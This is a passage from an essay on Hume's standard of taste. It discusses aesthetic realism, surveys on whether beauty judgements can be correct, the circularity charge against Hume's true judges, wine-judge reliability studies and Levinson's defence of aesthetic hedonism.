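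Watkins and Shelley then apply the same idea to art. In one example, an angel prevents anyone from seeing one of Picasso's masterpieces. In another, Leonardo da Vinci uses a yellow paint that instantly kills anyone about to look at his picture. No critic would approve of either painting, since no critic would see it, so the formula seems to imply that neither is any good. These cases are harder for the formula than the poem in the drawer, because a true judge who opened the drawer could read the poem and approve of it, while anyone who tries to look at these paintings is stopped or killed before seeing them.

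McGorrigan's best reply is that something can have a disposition even when circumstances prevent it from showing. A glass in thick packaging is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone hit the package. The Picasso likewise still has the power to please, but the angel prevents that power from showing. The formula should therefore be about what critics would feel if nothing interfered. Nobody can list every possible interference, but McGorrigan points out that people often make useful claims with similar gaps. For example, it's useful to say that exercise helps people with depression, even though regularly losing boxing matches might make it worse.

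The reply works only if "nothing interfered" means more than "nothing stopped a good painting from seeming good". Otherwise the formula would mean only that good works seem good when they seem good. McGorrigan thinks we can avoid this by ruling out particular kinds of obstacle, such as angels and sudden death, whatever the merits of the work. This works well for the angel, but Leonardo's paint is harder because the obstacle is part of the painting. Someone has to decide whether the paint's deadliness is a feature of the work or only prevents people from seeing it. As with flattery, that is hard to decide without some view of what matters in a painting.

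Another reply McGorrigan offers is to accept that a painting nobody can see is not good visual art. This is believable for paint that always kills, but less so for the Picasso, which would have lost its merit when the angel arrived and would get it back if the angel left.

Even if Watkins and Shelley are right, their argument doesn't show that praise is neither true nor false. Their examples work because it seems true that the hidden Picasso is good. These examples suggest that a work's merit may not depend on critics' responses at all, a stronger form of aesthetic realism than most philosophers of art accept.

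### Is realism less plausible for beauty than for morality?

Philosophers use "realism" for views of different strengths. Hanson (2018), in *Moral Realism, Aesthetic Realism, and the Asymmetry Claim*, uses it for a strong view with three parts: statements about beauty aim to state facts, there are such facts, and these facts don't consist in anybody's attitudes, including those that ideal critics would have. A realist in this sense thinks Venice would be beautiful even if ideal critics took no pleasure in it. Hanson notes that philosophers of art often call response-dependent theories realist too, but her definition would exclude them. It would apparently also exclude McGorrigan's view, although he calls it objectivism.

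Levinson defends a less demanding realism. In an exchange with him, Derek Matravers considered the philosopher Roger Scruton's objection that realism would absurdly make many words ambiguous. "Sad", for example, would have to name one property in a person and a different one in a melody. Matravers thought this was no more of a problem for Levinson than for anyone else. He was more impressed by the fact that people can't make an aesthetic judgement on someone else's word alone. If a friend tells me that a painting is two metres wide, I can then say so myself, but if she tells me that it is graceful, I still seem to need to look at it before I can judge that it is. A realist has to explain why testimony is enough for judging a painting's width but not its grace.

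Levinson suggested that many aesthetic properties are higher-order ways of appearing, roughly the overall look or sound a thing has because of its simpler features. This may help with the problem of testimony, since we would expect someone to have to look at a painting to judge how it looks. Another answer, from McGorrigan, is that other people's verdicts do give us evidence of merit, though it may be weak. That weakness doesn't show that there is no fact about merit.

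Levinson tentatively concluded that some aesthetic properties are response-dependent and others aren't. Adams (2011), in *A Balanced Reality for Aesthetic Properties*, argues that Levinson's position fares no better than an anti-realist one that treats these properties as dispositions. Simoniti, in *Beauty and power*, treats them as powers that objects have, and presents this as a form of realism. A power to affect observers sounds much like a disposition to affect them, so we can't infer much from the label "realist" about whether a theory allows a verdict to be false.

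Few philosophers accept realism about beauty in Hanson's strong sense, but a growing number accept the corresponding view of morality, on which slavery would be wrong even if ideal observers approved of it. Hanson challenges those who accept only the moral view to justify the difference. She examines five possible justifications and argues that none succeeds. Two of these are that a person must see a thing to judge its beauty and that no one can work out whether something is beautiful by applying principles.

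One of the five is that beauty depends on colours and sounds, which themselves depend on minds. Hanson replies that moral facts depend on minds in a similar way. For example, a sharp remark may be wrong because it hurt someone's feelings. Realists can accept this, but they deny that the remark was wrong because people would disapprove of it. Hanson thinks beauty's dependence on colour looks more like wrongness's dependence on hurt feelings, which doesn't threaten realism.

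Another justification is that beauty consists in giving pleasure to the right people. Hanson answers that this assumes realism is false and gives a realist no reason to agree. Realists can accept that beautiful things usually please us, as long as the pleasure isn't what makes them beautiful. Hanson also notes that "It's true but I don't believe it" sounds like a contradiction, while "It's beautiful but I don't like it" does not, which suggests that people can judge something beautiful without feeling pleasure.

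Hanson's argument has no bearing on whether realism is correct in either field. A philosopher who can't believe strong realism about beauty could respond by giving up strong realism about morality too. There are also arguments against strong realism that she doesn't discuss under these two headings. *Aesthetic Hedonism* defends the view that a work's value depends on the pleasure it can give an audience from the artist's own culture. It argues that no other view adequately explains why artistic excellence varies so much between cultures. Even on this view, some praise is false, such as calling an ode good when it would bore everyone who shared the poet's background.

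A popular argument for realism, made by the philosophers Nick Zangwill and Noël Carroll, is that it best explains why ordinary people argue about works of art as if one side were right and the other wrong. Many philosophers who reject realism have agreed that it is the common-sense view, but until recently hardly anyone had checked by asking the public.

### What do people mean by "this is good"?

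Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum*, asked 2,392 people in 19 countries to describe something they found very beautiful and then imagine meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. 7% said that only one of them would be correct, 41% said that both would be, and 52% said that neither would be, because it makes no sense to talk about correctness in such a case. The 7% were also less confident in their answer than the others.

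Only a minority in each region agreed with the philosophers. The proportion who said that only one person would be correct ranged from 4.8% in Europe to 22.0% in South and Southeast Asia (India and Indonesia). People in East Asia tended to say that both would be correct, while those in South America more often said that neither would be.

Cova and colleagues also checked whether people with more education would agree with Hume. They used general education as a rough substitute for experience with art, which they had not measured directly. Among people with a master's degree or similar, 3.6% said that only one person would be correct, compared with 10.1% of those whose education ended at high school. Of the participants who specialised in philosophy, 17% gave this answer, which is more than in the general population but still a small minority.

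The wording of the question may have exaggerated the result. If I find a painting beautiful and you do not, we may both be right about our own reactions. The researchers therefore ran two smaller studies in the United States. In the first, 13% of participants thought only one person could be correct when two people disagreed about whether they "find" a painting beautiful, compared with 70.2% when two people disagreed about whether a tower was round. In the second, the speakers said directly that the painting was or was not beautiful, and the figure for the painting rose to 23.3%. The original wording mattered, but a large majority still did not think one speaker had to be wrong.

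Hume might have replied that people treat tastes as equal only when the works are close in merit. Cova's *Experimental philosophy of aesthetics* reviews studies that tested this. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley found in 2008 that most people regarded claims such as "Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown" as matters of opinion. In 2020, Rabb and colleagues compared works that differed in age and reputation, and works that participants liked a lot or a little. None of these differences made participants treat the comparisons as more factual. Participants considered the comparisons about as subjective as a preference for one colour over another. This is evidence against Hume's claim about common sense, at least as a description of what people today tell researchers.

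Zangwill objected that people might say neither speaker is right because neither has good evidence, even if there is a correct answer. Cova tested this by adding an option for that situation. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose each answer for four of the disagreements he described.

| Disagreement | One is right | There is an answer, but neither can know it | Both are right, depending on the person or situation | Each is partly right | There is no fact of the matter |
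|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars is a smaller planet than Jupiter | 97.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Caesar ate soup on his 21st birthday | 15.0 | 45.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 30.8 |
| This hamburger is tasty | 1.9 | 0.9 | 61.7 | 8.4 | 26.2 |
| The *Mona Lisa* is beautiful | 2.8 | 2.8 | 41.1 | 11.2 | 40.2 |

The answers about Caesar's soup show that, as Zangwill claimed, some people say neither speaker is right when they mean only that neither can know. But hardly anyone gave that answer about the *Mona Lisa*. People were about as reluctant to say that one side was right about the painting as about the hamburger.

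A more serious criticism is that what people say about their verdicts may not match how they use them. Contesi, Terrone and colleagues, in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, point out that philosophers already knew people endorse the proverb about not disputing tastes. The puzzle was that the same people argue about films, defer to experts and dismiss some opinions as absurd. Contesi and colleagues compare this with employers who sincerely reject racism but still pass over applicants with names common among Black Americans. A questionnaire about the employers' beliefs would miss how they treat applicants. Contesi and colleagues conclude that the survey confirms that people endorse the proverb but doesn't test whether they follow it.

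This criticism is correct about what the survey measured, but it doesn't show that people are secretly realists. Cova and colleagues suggest that someone who argues about a painting may be trying to get another person to see it differently, without thinking that person has made a factual mistake. The distinction between good and bad taste is also poor evidence of hidden realism. In one study that Cova describes, most participants made that distinction for art, but they also thought it made sense for food and wine. Public opinion may also be less one-sided than the 7% figure suggests. Studies in Andow's *Further exploration of anti-realist intuitions about aesthetic judgment* (2021) suggest that people may not reject correctness as strongly as earlier research implied.

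The surveys weaken the argument that realism must be right because everyone already believes it, but they don't refute realism, as Cova and colleagues acknowledge. People could be mistaken about the nature of their own verdicts, just as they used the word "heat" successfully for centuries while misunderstanding what heat was. The results also make it risky to assume that anyone who says "this is beautiful" is making a claim about true judges. Many speakers may mean something closer to "I find this beautiful", or may think of beauty as relative to the person judging.

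People may mean something different by "this is good" than by "this is beautiful", and Cova and colleagues asked only about beauty. The purpose of the conversation probably matters too. Someone who shows a friend a photograph of a sunset and asks whether it is beautiful may only want to share the pleasure. A poet who asks whether her poem is good enough to send to a magazine wants to know how experienced readers will respond to it. If the answer is yes and those readers would find the poem weak, the answer gives her false information, even if Gracyk is right that "beautiful" by itself is neither true nor false.

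## How can true judges be recognised without first knowing which works are good?

A poet who wants to know how suitable readers would respond to her poem has to find some. She could look for people who admire good poetry, but then she would already have to know which poetry is good. Many readers of Hume's essay accuse him of the same circularity, saying that he defines good art by what good critics like, and good critics by their liking for good art.

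Peter Kivy set out the charge of circularity in three steps in a 1967 article, reprinted in Babich (2019), *Reading David Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste"*. Good works of art are those that good critics approve of, good critics are those who have Hume's five qualities, and critics who have the five qualities are those who approve of good works. Any group of friends who like the same poems could pass this test by calling the poems good because good critics like them, and calling themselves good critics because they like good poems.

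Hume clearly accepts something like the first two steps. Whether he is committed to the third depends on whether we can tell that someone has the five qualities without checking which works she likes.

### Which of the five qualities are circular?

Kivy thinks practice and comparison are the only qualities of Hume's true judge that we cannot recognise without first knowing which works are good. Hume describes practice as the frequent contemplation of "a particular species of beauty", and comparison as weighing different "species and degrees of excellence" against each other. Nobody could confirm that a critic had spent years with beautiful poems without knowing which poems were beautiful.

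Windsor replies convincingly that Hume uses "beauty" and "excellence" roughly as we use "artistic value", which even a poor work can have a little of. A critic therefore needs to have read many poems of different kinds, including bad ones, and we can find out what she has read without ranking any of it.

Good sense and freedom from prejudice are easier to recognise, because people also show them outside art. Kivy remarks that fools seldom make good critics, and we can usually recognise a fool from what he says about other subjects. A fair-minded magistrate may still be biased towards her brother's poems, but we can discover that he is her brother without judging the poems ourselves.

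Delicacy is the hardest of the five traits of a true judge to recognise without first knowing which works are good. Hume at one point calls it a "quick and acute perception of beauty and deformity", which sounds circular. Kivy tries to avoid the circularity by turning to Hume's earlier essay "Of the Delicacy of Taste and Passion" (1741), where delicacy of passion means strong emotional sensitivity to the events of one's life. Hume thought the two kinds of delicacy were closely connected. As evidence, he claimed that women had both more delicate passions than men and a more delicate taste in dress and other ornaments. Kivy suggests that we could therefore pick out people who probably have delicate taste by watching how they react to things other than art.

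Windsor points out that Hume advises people with delicate passions to cultivate a delicate taste, so that the pleasures of art will make up for their sorrows. This advice would be odd if they already had delicate taste. The two kinds of delicacy also seem to be different abilities. Someone with delicate passions feels ordinary events intensely, while someone with delicate taste notices what other people miss, so a person can have strong feelings and still not hear that a line of verse is clumsy.

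Perhaps we could test what critics notice and ignore what they like. The scholar Paul Guyer understands delicacy as perfect perceptual discrimination, which we could check by comparing a critic's report with the object, as the drinkers eventually did with the cask. Windsor thinks this leaves out too much. Many qualities of a poem are not on the page in the way the key was in the wine, because readers have to use their imagination to find them. Delicacy also involves feeling, so a proofreader could find every repeated word in a poem and still lack delicacy.

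If Windsor is right, Kivy has not shown how to recognise delicacy without first knowing which works are good. That would be a more serious problem than any with practice and comparison, because these can improve a critic's delicacy but can't replace it.

### Could there be true judges whom nobody can identify?

Jeffrey Wieand replies that the circle affects only our knowledge of who the true judges are, not whether there are any. Their verdicts might make some works beautiful and others ugly even if we had no good way to identify them. Similarly, someone in Scotland has the best memory for faces, though nobody knows who it is.

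Wieand's distinction is sound, and it means that an assistant that calls a poem masterful could be wrong because true judges would find the poem dull, even if no one could ever discover this. But as Wieand accepts, a standard that nobody can consult doesn't help the poet. Windsor adds that if we can't identify any true judges, we have no reason to think a standard exists. This objection is especially awkward for Hume, who held that an idea has meaning only if we can trace it to some experience.

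James Noxon defended the circle as an accurate description of history. Works survive because people who care deeply about art preserve them, and those people earn their reputations by appreciating such works. Windsor thinks this would be a good answer if Hume were only writing a history of taste. But Hume wants to justify ranking some people's taste above others', and the friends who like the same poems could give a similar account of themselves.

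### Starting from the test of time

Windsor's own solution is that the test of time lets Hume identify good works without relying on true judges. Nobody needs to know which of a work's admirers had delicate taste, because approval of the work is general. Critics can draw the rules of art from works that have lasted and use those rules to test a person's delicacy, as Hume's good critic does when she silences the bad one. People who pass can then judge new poems.

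Almost everyone says they admire masterpieces, and a person or an AI system can learn to praise Homer without noticing anything in the *Iliad*. This makes it hard to skip the rules and choose judges by their appreciation of masterpieces, as Levinson's account of true judges suggests. Sancho's kinsmen stood out by noticing particular faults in a wine that everyone expected to be good, and critics need the rules to confirm faults of that kind in a poem.

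Windsor's answer breaks the circle as long as the admiration that qualifies a work comes from readers in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, describes Hume's standard as the consensus of qualified judges over time and from several cultures. If only their admiration counted at the start, we would need to recognise them before we had any works to test them with. Windsor also has to deny that true judges help decide what the rules are, though some of Hume's interpreters give them that role.

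In practice, general admiration and expert opinion are hard to separate. Windsor notes that people often blame Caravaggio's long loss of reputation on attacks by Giovanni Baglione, a rival painter who wrote a biography of him, and credit its recovery to the critic Roberto Longhi. Windsor replies that it doesn't matter who starts the admiration if it becomes general and lasts. That seems right if Longhi persuaded people to look at the paintings and they enjoyed them. But if they were only repeating his opinion, their admiration would add little evidence to his.

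### Is fame just familiarity?

Fame also depends on power and access. People can admire a work only if somebody has copied, translated, taught or displayed it. Hume expected the influence of authority and prejudice to fade with time and distance, but schools, churches and empires can promote the same books for centuries. Many of Homer's readers in eighteenth-century London had read him at school, where a teacher told them he was great. Windsor points out that Hume's examples of excellence come from a narrow range of Western classics, and that Hume never says how many ages and nations are enough.

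Long fame across very different societies is still some evidence of merit, because it's hard to see how one school or government could have produced all of it. Obscurity is much weaker evidence of a lack of merit, since a neglected poem may never have been judged fairly. If critics drew their rules only from works that one tradition had preserved, the rules would be biased too, and critics would tend to find delicacy in people who had grown up with that tradition.

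The psychologist James Cutting has argued that familiarity explains much of how artistic canons form. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In a 2003 study, Cutting briefly showed students Impressionist paintings, showing lesser-known works four times as often as famous ones. These students preferred the lesser-known works more often than students who had not seen the pictures before.

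The paintings in Cutting's study were all fairly high quality, so the result doesn't show whether familiarity helps bad paintings too. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, describe an experiment that compared landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected English Pre-Raphaelite, with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American artist whom one reviewer accused of "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". According to the University of Leeds' announcement of the study, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, more than 100 students took part. In the middle of their classes, one group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times, while a control group saw none. Both groups later rated all the paintings.

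Students liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them repeatedly. This didn't happen with Millais's. According to the university's announcement, students came to like Millais's paintings more, but Meskin and colleagues report only that there was no similar decline in their own summary of the study.

Among Hume's five qualities, the experiment bears most directly on practice. Hume expected superficial work to become tiresome with repetition, and this seems to have happened with Kinkade. The result also somewhat supports the test of time, since it suggests that exposure alone does not make people like everything more. But a few viewings during a class are very different from three thousand years of reading Homer. The experiment also used only two painters, so something about Kinkade's style other than its quality may explain the result.

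The experiment also has a trace of the circle, because the researchers relied on critics' opinions to choose a bad painter. For a follow-up, they considered the painter Armen Eloyan, whose work a critic had described in terms of its "badness", but they came to like his paintings and so dropped them. If researchers remove a painter from the bad group whenever his work grows on them, they can't use that group to find out whether bad paintings grow on people.

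### Why should these qualities count?

Even if we can recognise the five qualities, Kivy thinks Hume faces an infinite regress. He imagines that Smith likes a poem and Jones doesn't. Smith mentions a critic who praised it, and Jones answers that the critic lacks good sense. Saying that someone has good sense partly describes her and partly expresses approval of her, so Smith and Jones have replaced a disagreement about the poem's value with one about the critic's. If they try to settle this by some further test, they can disagree about the test's value too. An anonymous reviewer similarly complained in 1757 that Hume "only leaves us in the same uncertainty as he found us".

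In another chapter of Babich's collection, MacLachlan notes that Hume seems to supply the objection himself. Near the start of the essay, Hume says there is little merit in telling people to be just or charitable, because the words already imply approval. Telling them to trust critics with good sense looks like the same kind of advice.

Windsor replies that we can check a critic's good sense and freedom from prejudice against matters of fact. For example, we can ask whether she followed the plot or noticed that the narrator contradicts himself. Jones may dislike her, but he can't reasonably say she misread the book if she didn't. This answers Kivy's version of the problem, but Windsor thinks Nick Zangwill has raised a deeper one. Whether a critic is left-handed is also a matter of fact, and nobody thinks being left-handed qualifies her. We need some reason to believe that Hume's five qualities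 make a person a better judge of art.

Hume thinks everyone agrees on the qualities that make a true judge. Windsor doubts that the agreement is so complete. Some critics, like Clement Greenberg, seem to manage without one of the qualities, and other qualities may belong on the list. Víctor Durà-Vilà argues that a critic sometimes needs courage to defend a work against the prejudices of her time. Windsor suggests that different kinds of art may need judges with different qualities, and that people who share an artistic culture could recognise those qualities in one another.

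Another way to defend Hume's list would be to test whether the qualities on it affect critics' verdicts. If practised critics give steadier verdicts than beginners, or are better at picking out books that readers still enjoy fifty years later, that is a reason to value practice. Someone could still ask why steadiness or lasting enjoyment matters, so this evidence wouldn't end the regress or force everyone to agree. But a poet who asks for an expert's opinion presumably wants a steady one.

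### Do expert judges agree with themselves?

Hume said that whether someone is a good critic is a question of fact, and researchers have tested it with wine, his own example. Wine is convenient because an organiser can serve a judge the same wine twice without her knowing, whereas a critic would probably recognise a poem. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, reports such tests from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four expert judges received 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year.

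About 10% of the judges gave identical samples scores within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. If this were also true of poetry, experts would be better at recognising a weak poem than at deciding which of the others was masterful.

Hodgson's results bear mainly on delicacy. A judge who gives the same wine both a bronze and a gold can't be responding reliably to its finer qualities. Delicacy seems to require consistency, though consistency isn't enough, since a judge who gave every wine a silver would be perfectly consistent. The judging conditions may partly explain the inconsistency, since a long series of wines may not allow the calm and attention Hume asked for.

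*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* turns the same idea into a formal test. Judges pass if they give similar scores to identical wines, and the test allows for the chance that someone will pass by luck. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many of those who failed had extensive professional experience. Evidently practice doesn't always make a critic's responses more exact, though it was supposed to. Perhaps it helps only when a judge can find out that she has made a mistake, which wine judges rarely can.

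Averaging several judges' scores should reduce error if their errors are independent, and with four equally unreliable judges the typical error is half that of a single judge. This adds a statistical reason to Hume's own for preferring a joint verdict. But averaging helps only if the judges are responding to something in common, and Hodgson (2009), in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, found little sign of this. Of 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won a gold medal in at least one, and 84% of those won no award in another.

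The second figure is less striking than it looks, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances to fail. More importantly, winning gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning gold at another. Judges at different competitions may have been looking for different things, or the wines may have been too close in quality to separate. Either way, a buyer could learn very little from a gold medal at one of these competitions about how the next one would judge the wine.

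### What can agreement between critics show?

Well-known wine critics agree with each other much more than Hodgson's results might suggest. In *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds*, Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) collected 25,907 ratings of 1,978 Bordeaux labels, counting each vintage separately. The ratings came from 14 professional critics or publications and 120 amateur users of the wine website Vivino. They measured how closely the ratings of each pair of raters matched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

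| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Critics with other critics | 0.60 |
| Critics with amateurs | 0.36 |
| Amateurs with other amateurs | 0.27 |

The critics had rated about 53% of the labels on average, and the amateurs about 5%, so the study is relevant to practice and comparison. Its results are what Hume would have predicted if those qualities bring people's tastes closer together. When the researchers randomly removed critics' ratings until they had about as many as the amateurs, the average agreement among critics hardly changed, so the difference was not simply due to the number of ratings. But the study doesn't show that experience caused the agreement, because people who already share the usual standards may be more likely to become critics.

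The critics also knew which wines they were tasting, so the study can't show that they were free from prejudice. A famous label could have raised all their scores together. Earlier studies of experts who tasted blind found average correlations between 0.2 and 0.5, which suggests that reputation may account for some of the agreement. Analytis and colleagues note that the critics in this study may also be more expert than the blind tasters. To use agreement as evidence of good judgement, researchers need to hide the label, or the author's name, from the judges.

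Analytis and colleagues propose a way to find good judges without knowing which wines are good. They wrote a program that predicts a person's preferences from the ratings of people with similar taste, then looked at whose ratings the program relied on most. By this measure, the critic Jeff Leve had the most potential to guide other drinkers, while the more famous Jancis Robinson ranked relatively low. Some of the amateurs ranked higher than most of the critics. In fields with correct answers, other researchers have found that people whose judgements resemble everyone else's tend to be more accurate.

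This method avoids the circle and doesn't depend on a critic's reputation. However, it finds people whose taste predicts other people's, while Hume's judge is supposed to notice what others miss. Ranking the drinkers in Sancho's story by how well they agreed with the rest, before the cask was empty, would have put his kinsmen last.

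## Why should anyone else care what true judges like?

Suppose true judges exist, we can find them, and they agree that Milton is better than the verses in greeting cards. A man who loves the greeting cards and finds Milton dull can accept all of this and still ask what it has to do with him. Levinson's 2002 article "Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem" is named for this question. Defending Hume against the charge of circularity doesn't answer it, because knowing who the true judges are doesn't give anyone a reason to follow them.

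A poet who wants to publish has an obvious reason to care, since experienced readers will decide whether a magazine takes her poem. The man with the greeting cards only wants to enjoy himself. If someone tells him that people with delicate taste prefer Milton, he learns something about those people. A listener with perfect pitch may suffer through a recital on a slightly flat piano that everyone else enjoys, and they have no obvious reason to envy her.

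### Levinson's answer

Levinson starts with works of art and then turns to critics. If a work has passed the test of time, that suggests it can reward almost anyone who learns to appreciate it. He calls such works masterworks.

People differ in how much they get out of a masterwork. One reader of the *Iliad* enjoys the fighting, while another also notices how Homer makes her pity both sides. Levinson's true judges are the critics who can appreciate masterworks fully. On this view, Hume's five qualities, which include delicacy and practice, qualify a critic because they help her get more out of great works, and traits that don't help with this, such as left-handedness, are irrelevant.

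Such critics can then judge other works. If they prefer one new poem to another, that is evidence that it offers a more rewarding experience to readers who can take it in. Everyone has some reason to want more rewarding experiences. So the man with the greeting cards should listen to true judges for the same reason that a walker choosing between two hills should listen to people who have climbed both. John Stuart Mill similarly ranked pleasures by which ones people prefer after experiencing both.

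On this account, true judges are guides. Riggle (2013) reports in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* that Levinson prefers to say the judges track a work's value rather than create it by approving of the work.

The argument gives the man a reason to develop his taste, but not much reason to open *Paradise Lost* tonight, because he would probably be bored. Learning to enjoy it might take him months, and he might enjoy greeting cards less afterwards. Hume thought many people can enjoy a fine passage as soon as somebody points it out, and Levinson's answer is most convincing when people can learn to enjoy a work that quickly.

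The man also needs to know what true judges would recommend. Van der Berg's survey *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics* reports Matthew Kieran's argument that ordinary people can't know this, because the judges' responses are too delicate for even people with fairly similar taste to predict. Van der Berg replies that philosophers may need true judges only to explain what makes a work good, and can leave practical advice to real critics. That reply defends the theory but gives little support to Levinson's answer to the real problem, which is supposed to offer the man guidance. He will have to rely on real critics and hope they are close enough to the ideal.

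### Is a poem good because reading it is worthwhile?

Levinson assumes that a work's aesthetic value lies in the worth of the experience it can give people. Philosophers call this aesthetic hedonism, and van der Berg describes it as the dominant view. Much of its appeal is that it explains why aesthetic value gives people reasons to act, since nobody needs an argument for wanting pleasure. If a poem's merit were instead a plain fact about it, like its having fourteen lines, the man with the greeting cards could admit the fact and see no reason to care about it.

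Hedonism alone doesn't favour true judges. If pleasure is what matters, a reader might reasonably think that his own pleasure should settle what is good for him to read. Few philosophers of art accept this, because it would mean that nobody's taste could be mistaken. So they have to explain why the judges' pleasures count for more than his.

Some great art is also unpleasant. Picasso's *Guernica* is shocking, and a viewer who found it merely enjoyable would have missed something. Levinson allows for this by asking whether an experience is worthwhile rather than pleasant. Shelley objects that shock and despair, unlike pleasure, can't complete an explanation of why something is valuable, because we still want to know what makes them worthwhile. A hedonist could answer that true judges value them, but that doesn't answer the man with the greeting cards, who asked why he should care what true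 judges value.

The main criticism of hedonism is that it gets the explanation backwards. David Davies describes how his experience of a Turner painting changed when he learned to understand it. He thinks it changed because he had recognised a value the picture already had. Similarly, Shelley says that when we watch a graceful dance, the gracefulness is a value of the dance, not of our experience.

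Van der Berg sets out a related objection about a drug or headset that reproduces the experience of seeing a great painting. If only the experience matters, nobody has an aesthetic reason to visit the museum instead. Most hedonists reply that the experience is valuable partly because it is an experience of that painting, so no drug could supply it. Shelley thinks this reply is circular, since it makes the painting good because the experience is valuable, and the experience valuable because the painting is good.

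Shelley's charge isn't decisive, because the experience might depend on the painting's actual colours and shapes without depending on their already being good. Davies's example is harder to answer. When people explain what they gained from understanding a picture, they usually describe the picture.

Shelley's objection about overrated works is a more serious problem for Levinson's answer. Hedonists can easily explain what is wrong with underrating a masterpiece, because the person misses out on pleasure. But someone who overrates a mediocre poem seems to get more pleasure from it, thanks to his mistake, than a true judge does. Hedonists usually add that an experience counts only if it rests on a correct understanding of the work. Shelley points out that this requirement sometimes reduces pleasure, so pleasure can't be what justifies it. If a flatterer convinces a man that his own dull poem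 is masterful, the man may enjoy rereading it for years, and a hedonist will struggle to say what he has lost.

One reply is that someone content with bad verse wastes time he could have spent on better poems. This works only if better poems would have rewarded him more than his favourites do. Levinson's answer therefore depends on the substantial claim that people who learn to appreciate masterworks get something from them that a contented lover of bad verse doesn't get from his favourites. The test of time gives that claim some support, because it shows that masterworks please many kinds of people, but it doesn't show how their pleasure compares with his.

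### Should anyone want to become a true judge?

If Levinson is right, everyone has some reason to become more like a true judge. But if true judges prefer whatever is best, people who perfect their taste will end up with the same preferences. The philosopher Alexander Nehamas has called a world in which everyone loves the same things a nightmare. Levinson saw the difficulty himself, because he thinks a person's preferences in art, which together he calls her aesthetic personality, partly make her who she is. In *Artistic Worth and Personal Taste*, Levinson (2010) tries to reconcile the importance of personal taste with the fact that some works are better than others.

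Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, illustrates the worry with a man named Oliver, who loves Proust, Radiohead and the painter Giorgio Morandi but is fairly indifferent to Mozart and Monet. Oscar, an ideal critic, offers him access to all the aesthetic value in the world. Oliver is tempted but fears losing his ties to the works he loves.

Levinson suggests three ways ideal critics could still differ. They reached the same taste through different histories. They can prefer different works among those they agree are equally great. And because they have different memories, the same work will affect them differently.

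Riggle rejects all three suggestions. Neither a person's history nor how an experience feels to her is a preference, so neither can be part of her aesthetic personality as Levinson defines it. Critics who agreed about everything from novels to songs would also probably have similar experiences, since those experiences are the reasons for their preferences. Finally, Riggle sees no reason to think that a choice between equally great works, such as looking at Warhol today rather than Robert Motherwell, reveals who a critic is.

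Riggle is right about passing moods, but a preference between equally good works can last a lifetime. A pianist who ranks Schubert and Brahms equally but plays only Schubert for fifty years has shown something about herself. Hume also expected good judges to differ in temperament and didn't blame them for it. So true judges need not be as alike as Nehamas fears, though they would still be more alike than most people are now.

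Riggle doubts that sameness is what should worry Oliver. He wouldn't mind if two thousand other people shared his taste. If everyone loved the same things, every room and song would delight him. It would also be odd for a woman to take up Brahms just because somebody with identical taste had chosen Schubert.

He thinks the real threat is to aesthetic love, his term for an attachment that makes a work an important part of someone's life. The American painter Charles Burchfield wrote in his journal that the nature around his home was all the beauty he wished for, and that he didn't envy Italians their skies. If the ideal is to seek out every kind of beauty, Burchfield's devotion has to count as a distraction.

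Perhaps a true judge could have such attachments too, but Riggle can't conceive of one person loving everything lovable, from ball gowns to death metal. He also doesn't think a critic with strong attachments could always imagine loving the rest, and he asks us to picture Audrey Hepburn loving death metal. A reviewer of his article mentioned Marty Friedman, a former guitarist in the heavy metal band Megadeth who became a Japanese pop star. Riggle answers that Friedman had lost interest in metal by then, so he had exchanged one love for another.

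The remaining possibility is that a judge admires what she doesn't love. Riggle finds this the most promising, but he suspects that people who set their attachments aside lose something essential to appreciation. That may be true of their private reading, but admiration often seems to be enough for judging. A good editor can recognise that a poem is excellent without loving it.

Riggle accepts that the ideal critic might still be a good standard of taste even if she is a bad model for how to live. Hume never said that people should try to become true judges. A pianist can rely on a tuner with perfect pitch without wanting perfect pitch herself, and Oliver can consult Oscar about a novel and still listen to Radiohead at home.

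### Judges without a court

In *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, Galgut (2012) compares true judges with judges in certain common-law traditions. Those judges' decisions in particular cases become precedents for later ones, so much of the law comes from their rulings. The comparison fits Galgut's view, which Windsor reports, that the verdicts of true judges largely constitute the rules of art.

This brings back the charge of circularity if we need the rules to identify the judges. Courts avoid this problem because governments appoint their judges and anyone can look up who they are, but no one appoints true judges.

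Comparing true judges with judges in court suggests a different answer to the real problem. A person who loses a lawsuit over a fence has to accept the ruling whether or not she agrees with it, because the court has authority over her and neighbours need some way to end such disputes. Disputes about art occasionally have to end too, such as when a jury must award a prize. But two friends who disagree about a poem are under no such authority, and they may be happy to go on arguing for years.

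### The Ultimate Argument Settler

In 1997, the comedian Tom Scharpling interviewed his comedy partner, the drummer Jon Wurster, on a New Jersey radio station. Wurster was posing as Ronald Thomas Clontle, a rock critic promoting a made-up book called *Rock, Rot, and Rule*, which he described as the "Ultimate Argument Settler". Clontle said he had talked to music fans in two college towns and sorted bands into those that rock, those that rule (which is better than rocking), and those that rot. The Beatles rocked, Puff Daddy ruled, and David Bowie and Neil Young rotted. Angry listeners phoned in, apparently believing that Clontle and his book were real.

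Hume would have agreed with several of the callers, because Clontle plainly lacked practice and comparison. He hadn't listened to any of the albums Neil Young made before 1989, and he thought the British band Madness had invented ska. But Hansen and Adams, in *The Hope of Agreement*, argue that the idea of such a book is absurd, because it leaves no room for the debate that makes conversations about art worth having.

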